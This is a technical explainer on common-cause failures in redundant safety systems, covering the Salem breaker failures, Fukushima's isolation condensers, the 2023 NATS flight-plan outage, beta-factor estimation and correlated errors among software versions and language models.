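| Item | Channel A | Channel B | Effect on both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure tapping | Tapping 1 | Tapping 1 | A blockage traps the old pressure, so neither channel trips |
| Electrical power | Battery A | Battery B | None from one battery failing |
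| Compressed air | Compressor 1 | Compressor 1 | Lost air closes both valves; water freezing in the vents can hold both open |
| Cooling and location | Control room | Control room | Heat or fire can disable both logic units |
| Clock and network | Own clock, no network | Own clock, no network | None |
| Software | Version 3 | Version 3 | Both make the same mistake on the same input |
| Input data | Trip setting from sheet 12 | Trip setting from sheet 12 | A wrong setting makes both trip too late |
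| Maintenance crew | Technician 1 | Technician 1 | One calibration error goes into both transmitters |
| Test schedule | First week of January | First week of January | A fault that reaches both in February can stay hidden for 11 months |

The shared tapping is the worst entry. Many systems raise an alarm when their channels' readings differ, but here both transmitters would show the same trapped pressure, so the alarm would not sound.

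The compressed air example shows why step 6 covers several kinds of failure. Wet air in a cold building could prevent both valves from closing, but an analyst who considers only a total loss of air would find just a spurious stop and might record the compressor as harmless.

For the tapping, the root cause might be a deposit in the pipe, and the coupling factor is the single pipe. Regular flushing addresses the root cause. A second tapping would remove the dependence on a single pipe, so it would also help against causes that people may not have thought to list, such as a dent or a wrongly closed hand valve. But two tappings on the same boiler can collect deposits at the same rate, so the crew should still flush them.

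Detailed drawings show which parts redundant channels physically share, but they often miss similarities between the channels. The NRC points out that even redundant components of different designs will probably share an environment and maintenance practices. The search for common causes should therefore include maintenance records as well as drawings.

### Two breakers at Salem

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two trip breakers in series in the power supply to the control rods. Opening either one cut the power that held up the rods, which then dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Twice in February 1983, Unit 1's protection system sent both breakers the signal to open, and neither opened.

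According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, each breaker had two devices that could open it. An undervoltage attachment opened the breaker when its coil lost power, and a shunt trip opened it when its coil received power. The automatic signal activated only the undervoltage attachment, while an operator's manual trip activated both.

On 22 February, with the reactor at 20 per cent power, an electrical fault upset the water supply to the steam generators. The water level fell far enough to trigger an automatic trip signal. Operators had already decided to shut down, and they tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds after the automatic signal. The shutdown looked normal, so the plant restarted.

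On 25 February the same signal failed again, at 12 per cent power. This time the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand, or about 30 according to another NRC notice. The shunt trips opened the breakers on both days.

*Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) records that the plant's staff discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when questions from NRC inspectors led them to look again at the computer printout. The failure had gone unnoticed for four days because the manual trip had succeeded. On the 25th, the operators saw the trip alarms but did not trust them, so they checked the state of the plant before acting. They had some reason for doubt, because later tests showed that a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could set off the alarm without starting a full trip.

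Both automatic channels worked correctly up to the breakers. Inside each undervoltage attachment, a latch had to release a lever, which then had to lift the breaker's trip bar. Friction prevented this. Dircks listed possible contributors, including dirt, wear, missing lubricant, corrosion from improper lubrication, and nicks from the vibration of repeated operation. He considered them cumulative, with wear from frequent use the most probable cause.

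The breakers had little tripping force to spare. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, expected that lifting a trip bar would take at most 31 ounces of force (about 0.9 kilograms), but one of the six breakers that investigators measured needed 38 ounces.

The two breakers shared several coupling factors. They were the same type, and the plant had done no preventive maintenance on any of its trip breakers since installing them. Westinghouse had issued maintenance advice in two bulletins in 1974, but the plant said it did not know they existed. After a breaker at Unit 2 stuck on 6 January 1983, workers supervised by a Westinghouse representative cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the undervoltage attachments on all of Unit 1's trip breakers. They did not follow the 1974 advice, and they treated every channel the same way.

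Another shared item was an equipment list, which would not appear on any wiring diagram. Staff used the list to decide which jobs needed a quality check, but the trip breakers were missing from it. The January work orders therefore described the job as unrelated to safety, and the quality department did not review it.

Each month the plant tested one of its two breakers by tripping it through the undervoltage attachment, so each breaker was tested this way every two months. The plant also operated the breakers every week through the shunt trip. This weekly exercise could not reveal a sticking undervoltage attachment, and it may have added to the wear. Both breakers had opened properly in reactor trips on 20 February, two days before the first failure.

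Repairs then destroyed some of the evidence. Shortly after the second event, workers lubricated all but one of the failed attachments, and nobody could reproduce the fault. The remaining one was damaged before investigators could inspect it.

NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* describes the requirements that followed. (An ATWS, or anticipated transient without scram, is a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.) Westinghouse plants had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. All plants had to track manufacturers' advice and test diverse trip features independently of one another.

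The first of these measures, a second trip device, drew an objection that applies to many safety improvements. ACRS (1983), the minutes of a subcommittee of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, records that the chairman asked how the device addressed a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. The NRC's Roger Mattson replied that it dealt with one aspect, and that other programmes would deal with maintenance. The shunt trip had opened both neglected breakers twice, which supports his first point. But the two devices act on the same breaker mechanism, so a seized mechanism would defeat both.

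A different make of breaker might not have helped either. ACRS records later problems with another Westinghouse model at McGuire and a General Electric model at San Onofre. NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983) puts the San Onofre failures in the same class as Salem's. Manufacturers had called the breakers reliable because of their long use outside the nuclear industry, but ACRS notes that this experience was with the shunt trip.

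NRC staff argued for a diverse shutdown system with its own means of interrupting power, citing the potential for common-cause failure. The final rule, issued in 1984, required a diverse shutdown system at reactors from two American manufacturers, but not at those from Westinghouse.

### Close signals at Fukushima

The two breakers at Salem shared a maintenance history. On 11 March 2011, a single protective function could shut both emergency cooling loops of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

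Each loop was an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside a tank of water, condenses and runs back by gravity, so the loop needs no pump. According to the American Nuclear Society, the steam line normally stays open and a valve in the return line stays closed. High reactor pressure opens the return valve. The tank holds enough water for about eight hours of cooling.

The pipes carry reactor steam outside the containment, where a break would release radioactive steam and drain cooling water from the reactor. Unit 1 therefore had circuits that detected a break and closed four valves on the affected loop. These circuits were de-energise-to-trip, so if they lost control power, they sent the same close signals as for a real break.

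The tsunami flooded the plant's electrical rooms and cut off both AC and DC power. When the control circuits lost power, they signaled the valves on both loops to close. A protective function meant to guard against leaks had therefore disabled another that removed heat. The flood was the root cause, and the coupling factors were the vulnerable electrical supplies and the shared response to losing them.

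The valves' final positions depended on the order in which the power supplies failed. Each valve was driven by a motor and needed power to move. The two valves inside the containment used alternating current, and the two outside used direct current. A valve stayed where it was if its motor lost power before the false signal came, and stopped partway if the motor lost power during the stroke.

This is why accounts differ. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condensers did not work from then on. Nuclear Engineering International reports a study by the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, which also concludes that cooling stopped after the tsunami. The study attributes this only partly to the valves and suggests that hydrogen may have collected in the system and contributed.

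The operators' observations that evening suggest that the valves inside the containment had not closed completely. By 18:18 some indicator lights had come back, and the operators opened the outer valves on loop A. They briefly saw steam coming from the condenser's vent. Steam from the reactor could have reached the condenser only if the valves inside the containment were at least partly open. The steam from the vent soon stopped, which could mean that those valves were nearly shut or that there was hydrogen in the condenser's tubes.

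The false signals were only one reason the condensers were idle. Operators had been starting and stopping them to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and had closed the return valve on loop A a few minutes before the flood. Without the flood, they could have reopened it from the control room. The loss of power disabled both the operators' controls and the valve indicators, so for hours people on the site disagreed about whether the condensers were working.

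Closing the valve on loss of power made sense if a pipe had broken, but not if the reactor had lost its other cooling. A valve that stayed in position when its detection circuit lost power would have left the cooling path open, but it would not have isolated a leak if a pipe broke during a blackout. Designers could reduce this conflict by giving the detection circuit a separate supply in a place that the same flood could not reach. Analysts could have found the conflict by checking how every protective function would respond to the loss of each shared supply.

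### One flight plan, two computers

Ordinary data can also cause redundant channels to fail together. On 28 August 2023, a computer system at NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, stopped processing flight plans. Its primary and backup computers had both shut themselves down within 20 seconds.

NATS explained the sequence in a preliminary report the following month. The system took flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, and extracted the part of each route that crossed British airspace. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed two waypoints abbreviated DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France.

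Each plan came with two lists of waypoints, the airline's original list and a longer one from Eurocontrol. The software failed in these steps:

1. It found where the flight would enter and leave British airspace, using the longer list.
2. It looked for the exit point in the airline's list, which did not include it.
3. It therefore tried later points from the longer list until one matched. That point was DVL, meaning Deauville.
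4. It matched the name to the first DVL in the airline's list, which was Devils Lake.
5. The flight now appeared to leave Britain before entering it, so the software could not extract a valid route.

The program could not set aside one impossible plan. It treated the contradiction as a critical error and stopped to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and stopped for the same reason.

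The root cause was the software's handling of the repeated name. The coupling factors were the identical software on both computers and the automatic handover of the same input. A second computer protects against hardware failures such as a broken disk or power supply, but the hardware on both machines was working. The fault had stayed hidden for about five years because none of the more than 15 million flight plans the system had processed had involved this combination.

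Controllers could still see and direct aircraft, and the wider system held about four hours of earlier flight data. After that, staff had to enter flight plans by hand, which was so slow that NATS restricted the number of flights. An independent review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority found that the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers and that an engineer on call at home needed about 90 minutes to reach the site. The same few people had to restore both machines, so staffing was a second shared dependency.

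Different software on the backup might have handled the name correctly, but an independent team could have misread the same requirement. A simpler defence would have been to reject any plan the program could not interpret, pass it to a person and go on to the next. That would have kept both computers running, as long as the program could reject a plan without corrupting its other data.

### Matching the defence to the cause

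Each defence breaks some couplings and leaves others alone.

| Defence | Causes it addresses | Causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Fire, flood, impact, local heat | The same mistake made in both places |
| Electrical isolation | A fault voltage spreading between channels | A wrong but normal-looking signal |
| Different equipment | A defect in one design or production batch | Shared supports, wrong requirements |
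| Separate crews | One person repeating a mistake | An error in the procedure they all follow |
| Staggered testing | A new fault staying hidden in both channels until one annual test date | Faults that the test cannot reveal |

The separation between redundant channels has to match the reach of the hazard. If two cabinets stand a metre apart, one may survive a small electrical fire in the other, but a flood in the room would disable both. At Fukushima, two electrical rooms in different locations would also have needed different heights or watertight doors to protect against flooding.

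Electrical isolation usually means a device that passes a signal but blocks fault current, such as a light source and detector separated by a gap. It would stop a damaged cable in one channel from energising the other, but it would have let the flight plan through because that arrived as a normal electrical signal.

IEC 61508, the safety standard for electronic systems, includes a checklist of 37 questions on defences against common-cause failures. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, propose 33 more, mostly on human factors and programmable controllers. The combined list includes questions about whether signal cables run separately at every point, whether different people maintain each channel at different times, and whether a written system requires staff to trace the root cause of each component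 failure and inspect similar parts. Under such a system, staff at Salem would have checked every other breaker for the same problem when one at Unit 2 failed a test in August 1982.

It is useful to ask whether the maintenance crew staggers its work, letting one channel's automatic checks run satisfactorily before anyone starts on the next. If a technician puts the wrong grease in channel A, the crew then has a chance to find out before doing the same to channel B. This works only if the checks exercise the greased part and the fault appears before work on channel B begins. If the grease takes a month to harden, a test the next morning may still pass.

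Staggering tests also shortens the time a shared fault can go undetected. If the boiler's technician tests channel A in January and channel B in July, a fault that reaches both channels in February can show up in July instead of the following January. This requires no extra tests, but it works only if someone checks A as soon as the fault is found in B. Salem already staggered its monthly tests but not the January maintenance.

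Separate crews cost more, and small sites may have only one qualified technician. Having a second person calibrate channel B with a different reference instrument would remove much of the risk from the boiler, but adding a second person would help very little if both used the same faulty instrument.

### What the nuclear rules require

US nuclear rules, in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, require a protection system to have enough redundancy and independence that no single failure stops it from working. Under these rules, several failures from a single occurrence count as one failure. Read literally, this definition covers a fire that burns two cables or a flood that disables two batteries.

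In practice, engineers apply the single-failure rule more narrowly. IEEE 379, the industry standard for this analysis, excludes common-cause failures from design deficiencies, manufacturing errors, maintenance errors and some environmental effects, and relies on quality control, equipment qualification and other measures to deal with them. Salem's two breakers could therefore pass a single-failure analysis, since either could stop the reactor if the other broke. The analysis did not cover the possibility that one neglected maintenance programme would disable both. A separate rule in Appendix A requires diversity in function or component design, but only to the extent practical.

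Another rule requires protection systems to be separate from control systems. A control system keeps a process within its normal range, and a protection system stops the process when control fails. If the two share a sensor, a fault in that sensor can both start an accident and weaken the protection against it.

For example, suppose three sensors measure the water level in a steam generator. The protection system trips the reactor when two of the three show a low level, and the controller that feeds in water uses sensor 1. If sensor 1 sticks at a high reading, the controller cuts the water supply and the real level falls. Sensor 1 still reads high, so one further failure, in sensor 2 or sensor 3, would prevent the trip.

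The rule allows sharing only if the channels that remain after such a fault still meet all the requirements for reliability and redundancy. Three sensors are not enough here. If a fourth is added and a trip still takes two votes, any two of the three sensors left after the fault can trip the reactor.

Designers can instead feed the controller the middle of the three readings. One sensor stuck high then cannot make the controller cut the water, because the middle reading is never outside the range of the two good ones. The fault no longer creates the demand, so three sensors can be enough.

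### When extra equipment adds a route

The middle-value circuit connects all three protection channels to one controller, so a fault voltage in the controller could travel back along those connections and reach every channel. Each connection therefore needs an isolating device at the protection end. Designers also have to check that a short circuit on the controller's side doesn't change the protection reading.

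The second trip device at Salem had a similar drawback. A shunt coil needs power to act, so the protection system acquired new wiring, a dependence on battery power and a way for stray voltage to trip the reactor. The second device also made a routine test less informative, because a tester who sends one signal to both devices can't tell which one opened the breaker. An undervoltage attachment could stay stuck undetected through years of such tests, which is why the NRC's demand for independent testing matters as much as the second device.

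Fast human action can hide a failure in the same way. After Salem, the NRC considered telling operators to trip the reactor by hand whenever they saw a trip demand, without first checking whether the automatic system had worked. E. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS subcommittee, called this dangerous because it would conceal automatic failures. The NRC staff answered that operators should not troubleshoot during an emergency. The staff were right that diagnosis should wait, but the plant then has to check the recorded breaker times after every shutdown, which Salem failed to do on 22 February.

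Links for comparing channels also need scrutiny. They help to find a drifting sensor, but they can also carry a fault from one channel to the other. Govardhan Rao and colleagues use a checklist that covers whether the design limits cross-connections to diagnostic and voting information. It also favours simple systems, with no more than about ten inputs or outputs per channel.

Using different equipment in redundant channels adds procedures, spare parts and chances to use the wrong one. If the boiler's owner replaced transmitter B with another make, a single technician would have to remember two calibration methods. The change would protect against a defect in one make but not against the blocked tapping. A temperature sensor in its own pocket in the boiler would be a better choice, because the temperature of boiling water rises with its pressure and the sensor needs no tapping. It would respond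 more slowly, so the owner would have to show that it could still trip the boiler in time.

Before buying the new sensor, the owner should add a third column for it to the dependency table. If the installer runs the sensor's signal through logic unit A to avoid buying another cabinet, the sensor will not depend on the blocked pipe, but it will still share channel A's electronics, software and gas valve.

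## Estimating how often redundant channels fail together

A dependency table shows what two channels share, but not how often a shared cause will disable both. To decide whether the boiler's trip system is good enough, an engineer has to estimate that frequency, usually with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a channel's failure rate due to shared causes.

### From one channel to two

Suppose a channel suffers dangerous undetected failures at a constant rate λ. Such a failure would stop the channel from acting on demand, and it stays hidden until the next proof test because no automatic check reveals it. The crew runs this test at intervals of τ, finds every such failure and repairs it at once.

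At time t after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is about λt, as long as this is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. A demand can come at any moment, so the average probability of failure on demand is half the maximum:

P(one channel) ≈ λτ/2

If two channels fail independently and the crew tests them together, the probability that both are down at time t is (λt)². The average of t² over the interval is τ²/3, so:

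P(two independent channels) ≈ (λτ)²/3

Squaring the single-channel average gives only (λτ)²/4. The true figure is higher because each channel's probability of being down peaks at the same time, just before their shared test.

The β-factor model splits each channel's failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. The shared part behaves like a single channel, since one cause disables both:

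P(two channels) ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

Take λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 114 years, and a yearly test, so that τ is 8,760 hours.

| Arrangement | Independent term | Shared term | Total | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | – | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | – |
| Two channels, β = 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 171 times |
| Two channels, β = 2% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 times |
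| Two channels, β = 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 times |

The shared term makes up 78% of the total at β = 2% and 95% at β = 10%. It exceeds the independent term once β passes about 0.6%. The improvement from a second channel cannot exceed a factor of 1/β, so at β = 10% it stays below tenfold however reliable the channels are.

Testing both channels twice as often halves the common-cause term. Staggering their yearly tests has the same effect, provided that a fault found in one channel prompts a check of the other.

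Better components are a less certain remedy because they do not make floods or wrong calibration sheets rarer. If the owner buys transmitters that fail a tenth as often, the formula also cuts the estimated rate of shared failures tenfold, because β multiplies the whole failure rate. But the true β would rise, so an engineer who kept the old value would underestimate how often the channels fail together.

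The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives a fuller example that includes repair times, and common-cause failure dominates there too. An overpressure protection function has three pressure transmitters, a logic unit and two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. With β at 10 per cent for the valves and a yearly test, the function fails on about 1.3 demands in 1,000. Common-cause failure of the valves alone accounts for about 70 per cent of that.

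### Scoring β with a checklist

Few plants have enough failures of their own to measure β. Annex D of IEC 61508-6 therefore estimates it from the standard's checklist of defences. Each "yes" earns points in one or both of two columns. For failures that only a proof test reveals, the engineer adds up both columns and looks up the total:

| Total score | β for logic units | β for sensors and final elements |
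|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to under 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to under 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

The first column gets extra weight when automatic diagnostics are fast. This lowers the β for detected failures, because a check may catch a fault in one channel before the same cause affects the other.

The table is coarse because it has only four rows. A sensor pair that scores 69 gets a β of 5 per cent, while one that scores 70 gets 2 per cent. In the earlier example, that single point would cut the calculated failure probability from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A real improvement may also leave β unchanged if the score stays within the same row. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) criticise this effect for measures that separate the channels, in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They also think the 10 per cent ceiling may be too low for some plants.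 An older scoring method, published by Humphreys in 1987, allowed values up to 30 per cent.

According to the 61508 Association, engineers typically skip the evaluation and use the most conservative value. That is reasonable if the value is high enough, but the estimate then stays the same even if the owner has installed a second tapping or uses a separate maintenance crew.

### Three or more channels

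The plain β-factor model assumes that channels fail either one at a time or all together. It therefore gives the same common-cause term to two channels, to three channels where any one can trigger a shutdown (1oo3), and to three channels where two must agree (2oo3). This can't be right, because a cause that disables two of three channels defeats 2oo3 but not 1oo3.

PDS, a calculation method from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the oil industry, corrects for this. It redefines β as the probability that, if one specific channel has failed, a second specific channel fails from the same cause. It then multiplies the shared term by a factor that depends on the voting arrangement.

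The factors follow from an assumption about the third channel. Any given pair fails together at a rate βλ. Suppose the third channel also fails in half of those events:

1. All three fail together at a rate of 0.5βλ, so the factor for 1oo3 is 0.5.
2. Three channels contain three pairs, and adding up their rates gives 3βλ.
3. This sum counts each triple failure three times instead of once, so the analyst subtracts 2 × 0.5βλ.
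4. The result is 2βλ, so the factor for 2oo3 is 2.

The same λ, yearly test and β of 10 per cent then give:

| Arrangement | If independent | Plain β-factor model | With voting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2oo3 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1oo3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The third channel in a 1oo3 system only halves the risk once shared causes are included, though the improvement appears much larger if failures are assumed to be independent.

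IEC 61508-6 has its own voting factors, including 1.5 for 2oo3. In the 61508 Association's example, applying that factor to the transmitters and their input modules lowered the function's risk reduction from 777-fold to 717-fold. Allowing for proof tests that miss some faults lowered it to 295-fold, so test quality mattered far more than the voting correction in that design.

In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) present PDS as a way to overcome weaknesses in the IEC standards, but they warn that its results are a basis for comparing designs and following trends, not true values.

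The alpha-factor model, common in nuclear risk studies, uses counts of failure events instead of the assumption about the third channel. The factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k channels fail. Suppose records for groups of three channels contain 100 failure events, of which 90 disabled one channel, 7 disabled two and 3 disabled all three. Then α₁ is 0.90, α₂ is 0.07 and α₃ is 0.03. Ten of the 100 events would have defeated a 2oo3 group, and three would have defeated a 1oo3 group.

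The α values are fractions of events, whereas β is a fraction of failed channels, so analysts can't use them interchangeably. Here the 100 events involve 113 failed channels, 23 of them in shared events, so β is about 20 per cent. The alpha-factor model's drawback is that it needs enough multiple failures to fill each category. In the example, α₃ is based on three events, and one more would raise it by about a third.

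### What offshore equipment showed

Handbooks for the Norwegian oil industry used β values of 5 to 7 per cent, based largely on expert judgement and nuclear experience. To replace these with field data, Hauge, Hoem and their colleagues at SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications, covering three to four years at six oil and gas installations, in meetings with the people who ran the equipment. They counted a shared failure when similar components failed from the same root cause and the crew found the failures in the same test, or at about the same time in operation.

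| Equipment | β in the 2013 handbook | Suggested β | Dangerous undetected failures that came in shared events | Units reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% | 68 of 279 | 1,120 |
| Blowdown valves | 5% | 12% | 17 of 73 | 228 |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% | 23 of 44 | 458 |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% | 32 of 148 | 2,356 |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% | 20 of 74 | 2,239 |
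| Fire detectors | 7% | 15% | 19 of 65 | 5,921 |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% | 32 of 112 | 1,746 |

Roughly a quarter of all these failures came in shared events, yet the suggested β values are lower. The level transmitters show why. They had 54 dangerous undetected failures: 41 single ones and three shared events that took out nine, two and two transmitters. Hauge and colleagues estimated β in three ways:

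- Dividing the 13 failures in shared events by all 54 gives 24 per cent. This is too high for a redundant pair, because it counts a failure as shared even if the pair's other transmitter kept working.
- Counting each shared event as one pair gives 6/(41 + 6), or 13 per cent. This treats the event with nine failures as if it had only two.
- The PDS definition asks how likely a second, named transmitter is to fail with the first. It gives 18 per cent if the transmitters come in groups of nine.

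The third estimate carried the most weight in the suggested values, but its weakness is the assumed group size. The records did not show which transmitters belonged together, so the team used the size of the largest event, nine. If all groups are equal, this is the smallest possible size and therefore gives the highest β, calculated as (9×8 + 2×1 + 2×1)/(8 × 54). For groups of 20, the 8 in the denominator becomes 19 and β falls to about 7 per cent, close to the old handbook value.

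The second estimate does not depend on group size, and for every type of equipment it was at least twice the handbook value. But it also counts failures in separate safety functions, such as two blowdown valves on neighbouring parts of the process. The handbook values were probably too low, but the data are not enough to determine by how much. The team used its judgement to lower most of its estimates. For fire dampers, the third method gave 37 per cent and the team suggested 20 per cent.

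The differences between sites matter more than the choice of estimator. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5 per cent at one installation to 40 per cent at another. In the two-channel example, the probability of failure on demand would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at the first site and 1.8 × 10⁻³ at the second, where adding the second channel would reduce it by a factor of only 2.5. A plant that uses the average of 12 per cent could overestimate or underestimate its own β, so it needs to count its own shared failures. The reviewers found that plants seldom did this and had recorded many multiple failures as unrelated entries in the maintenance system, even when several similar components had failed in the same way.

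The study covers sensors, valves and dampers but leaves out logic units, because the sites did not label them well enough to trace their failures. It therefore gives no β for logic units or the software they run.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software does not wear out, and identical copies of a program share all its faults. One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which different people each write a program from the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. Early reliability calculations assumed that these programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption.

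Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. They received 15 sample inputs for debugging, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

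They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog analysis, puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. Programs written in different places also failed together more often than expected. One Irvine program failed on 936 inputs, and a Virginia program also failed on 325 of those, compared with about two if their failures had been independent.

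The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

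Voting still helped. Based on the published counts, a vote among three programs picked at random would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They called the programming casual, the problem small and the acceptance tests inadequate. They also cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

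Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, but a voter is defeated by failures on the same input, which quite different faults can cause. They argued that poor quality could not explain the result, because their programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier UCLA experiment. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

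The strongest support came from a separate NASA-led experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to the reply, teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and these did not fail independently either. The objection about size is harder to dismiss, because the 1986 programs averaged about 550 lines, and Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other applications.

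### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200-test screening.

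On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures, which the paper presents as strong evidence that the approach is useful.

However, the groups behind these averages differ sharply. The other 5,452 groups must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. These numbers are consistent with a cluster of about 18 programs that all fail on nearly the same inputs, which would leave any group containing two of them with almost no protection. The Shape of Code's counts also support this, with 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs, so changing the language evidently did not break up the cluster.

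Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had judged that none of the common faults in their own programs came from ambiguity. The two teams may have found different faults. If the specification causes the shared failures, rewriting it will help more than adding more models.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. A solution counted as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. Taking a majority among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, that share fell below 30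 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

Correlated errors also appear outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and more answer options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

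Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key would also make good models appear to share mistakes, since they would agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong. These effects could explain part of the agreement, but not why models from one company agree more.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the errors were independent. The paper compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is loose because the human figures come from other research, and any group of sensible forecasters will err in the same direction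 when an unlikely event happens.

These results matter to anyone who uses one model to check another. Suppose a working model and a checking model are each wrong on 10 per cent of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, and the checker approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent of questions, and they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent. Now suppose the checker is still wrong on 10 per cent of questions overall, but is wrong on half the questions that the worker gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those shared errors, as in Kim's first set, the checker would approve a wrong answer on 3 per cent of questions, nine times as many as with independent errors.

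Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model's answers in place of the answer key. The judging model overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it marked mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

The right measure of a checker is how often it catches errors the working model has actually made, not how accurate it is on ordinary questions. A check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as running the code or looking up an account balance, may be more useful than a second model. The same caution applies to a model that decides when another should stop.

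### Faults that a rate cannot describe

A β value summarizes past failures of many similar components, so it cannot give the probability of a specific design fault that always acts when its conditions occur. At NATS, the flight plan that stopped the primary computer was certain to stop the backup too, while a broken disk in one would have left the other running. A β averaged over both cases would understate the chance of joint failure in the first and overstate it in the second.

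The formula λτ/2 does not fit a design fault either, because it assumes that a fault appears at a random time and that the next proof test finds it. A design fault is present from the first day and stays undetected through every test that does not recreate the conditions that trigger it. The probability of failure on demand is then the fraction of demands that occur under those conditions.

That fraction can be very high if the emergency itself creates the conditions. On one installation in SINTEF's data, the emergency shutdown valves on the risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, closed at normal pressure but not at low pressure. Low pressure was one of the signals that required them to close. The data record this as a single shared event with ten failures, but in a low-pressure emergency every one of those valves would have stayed open.

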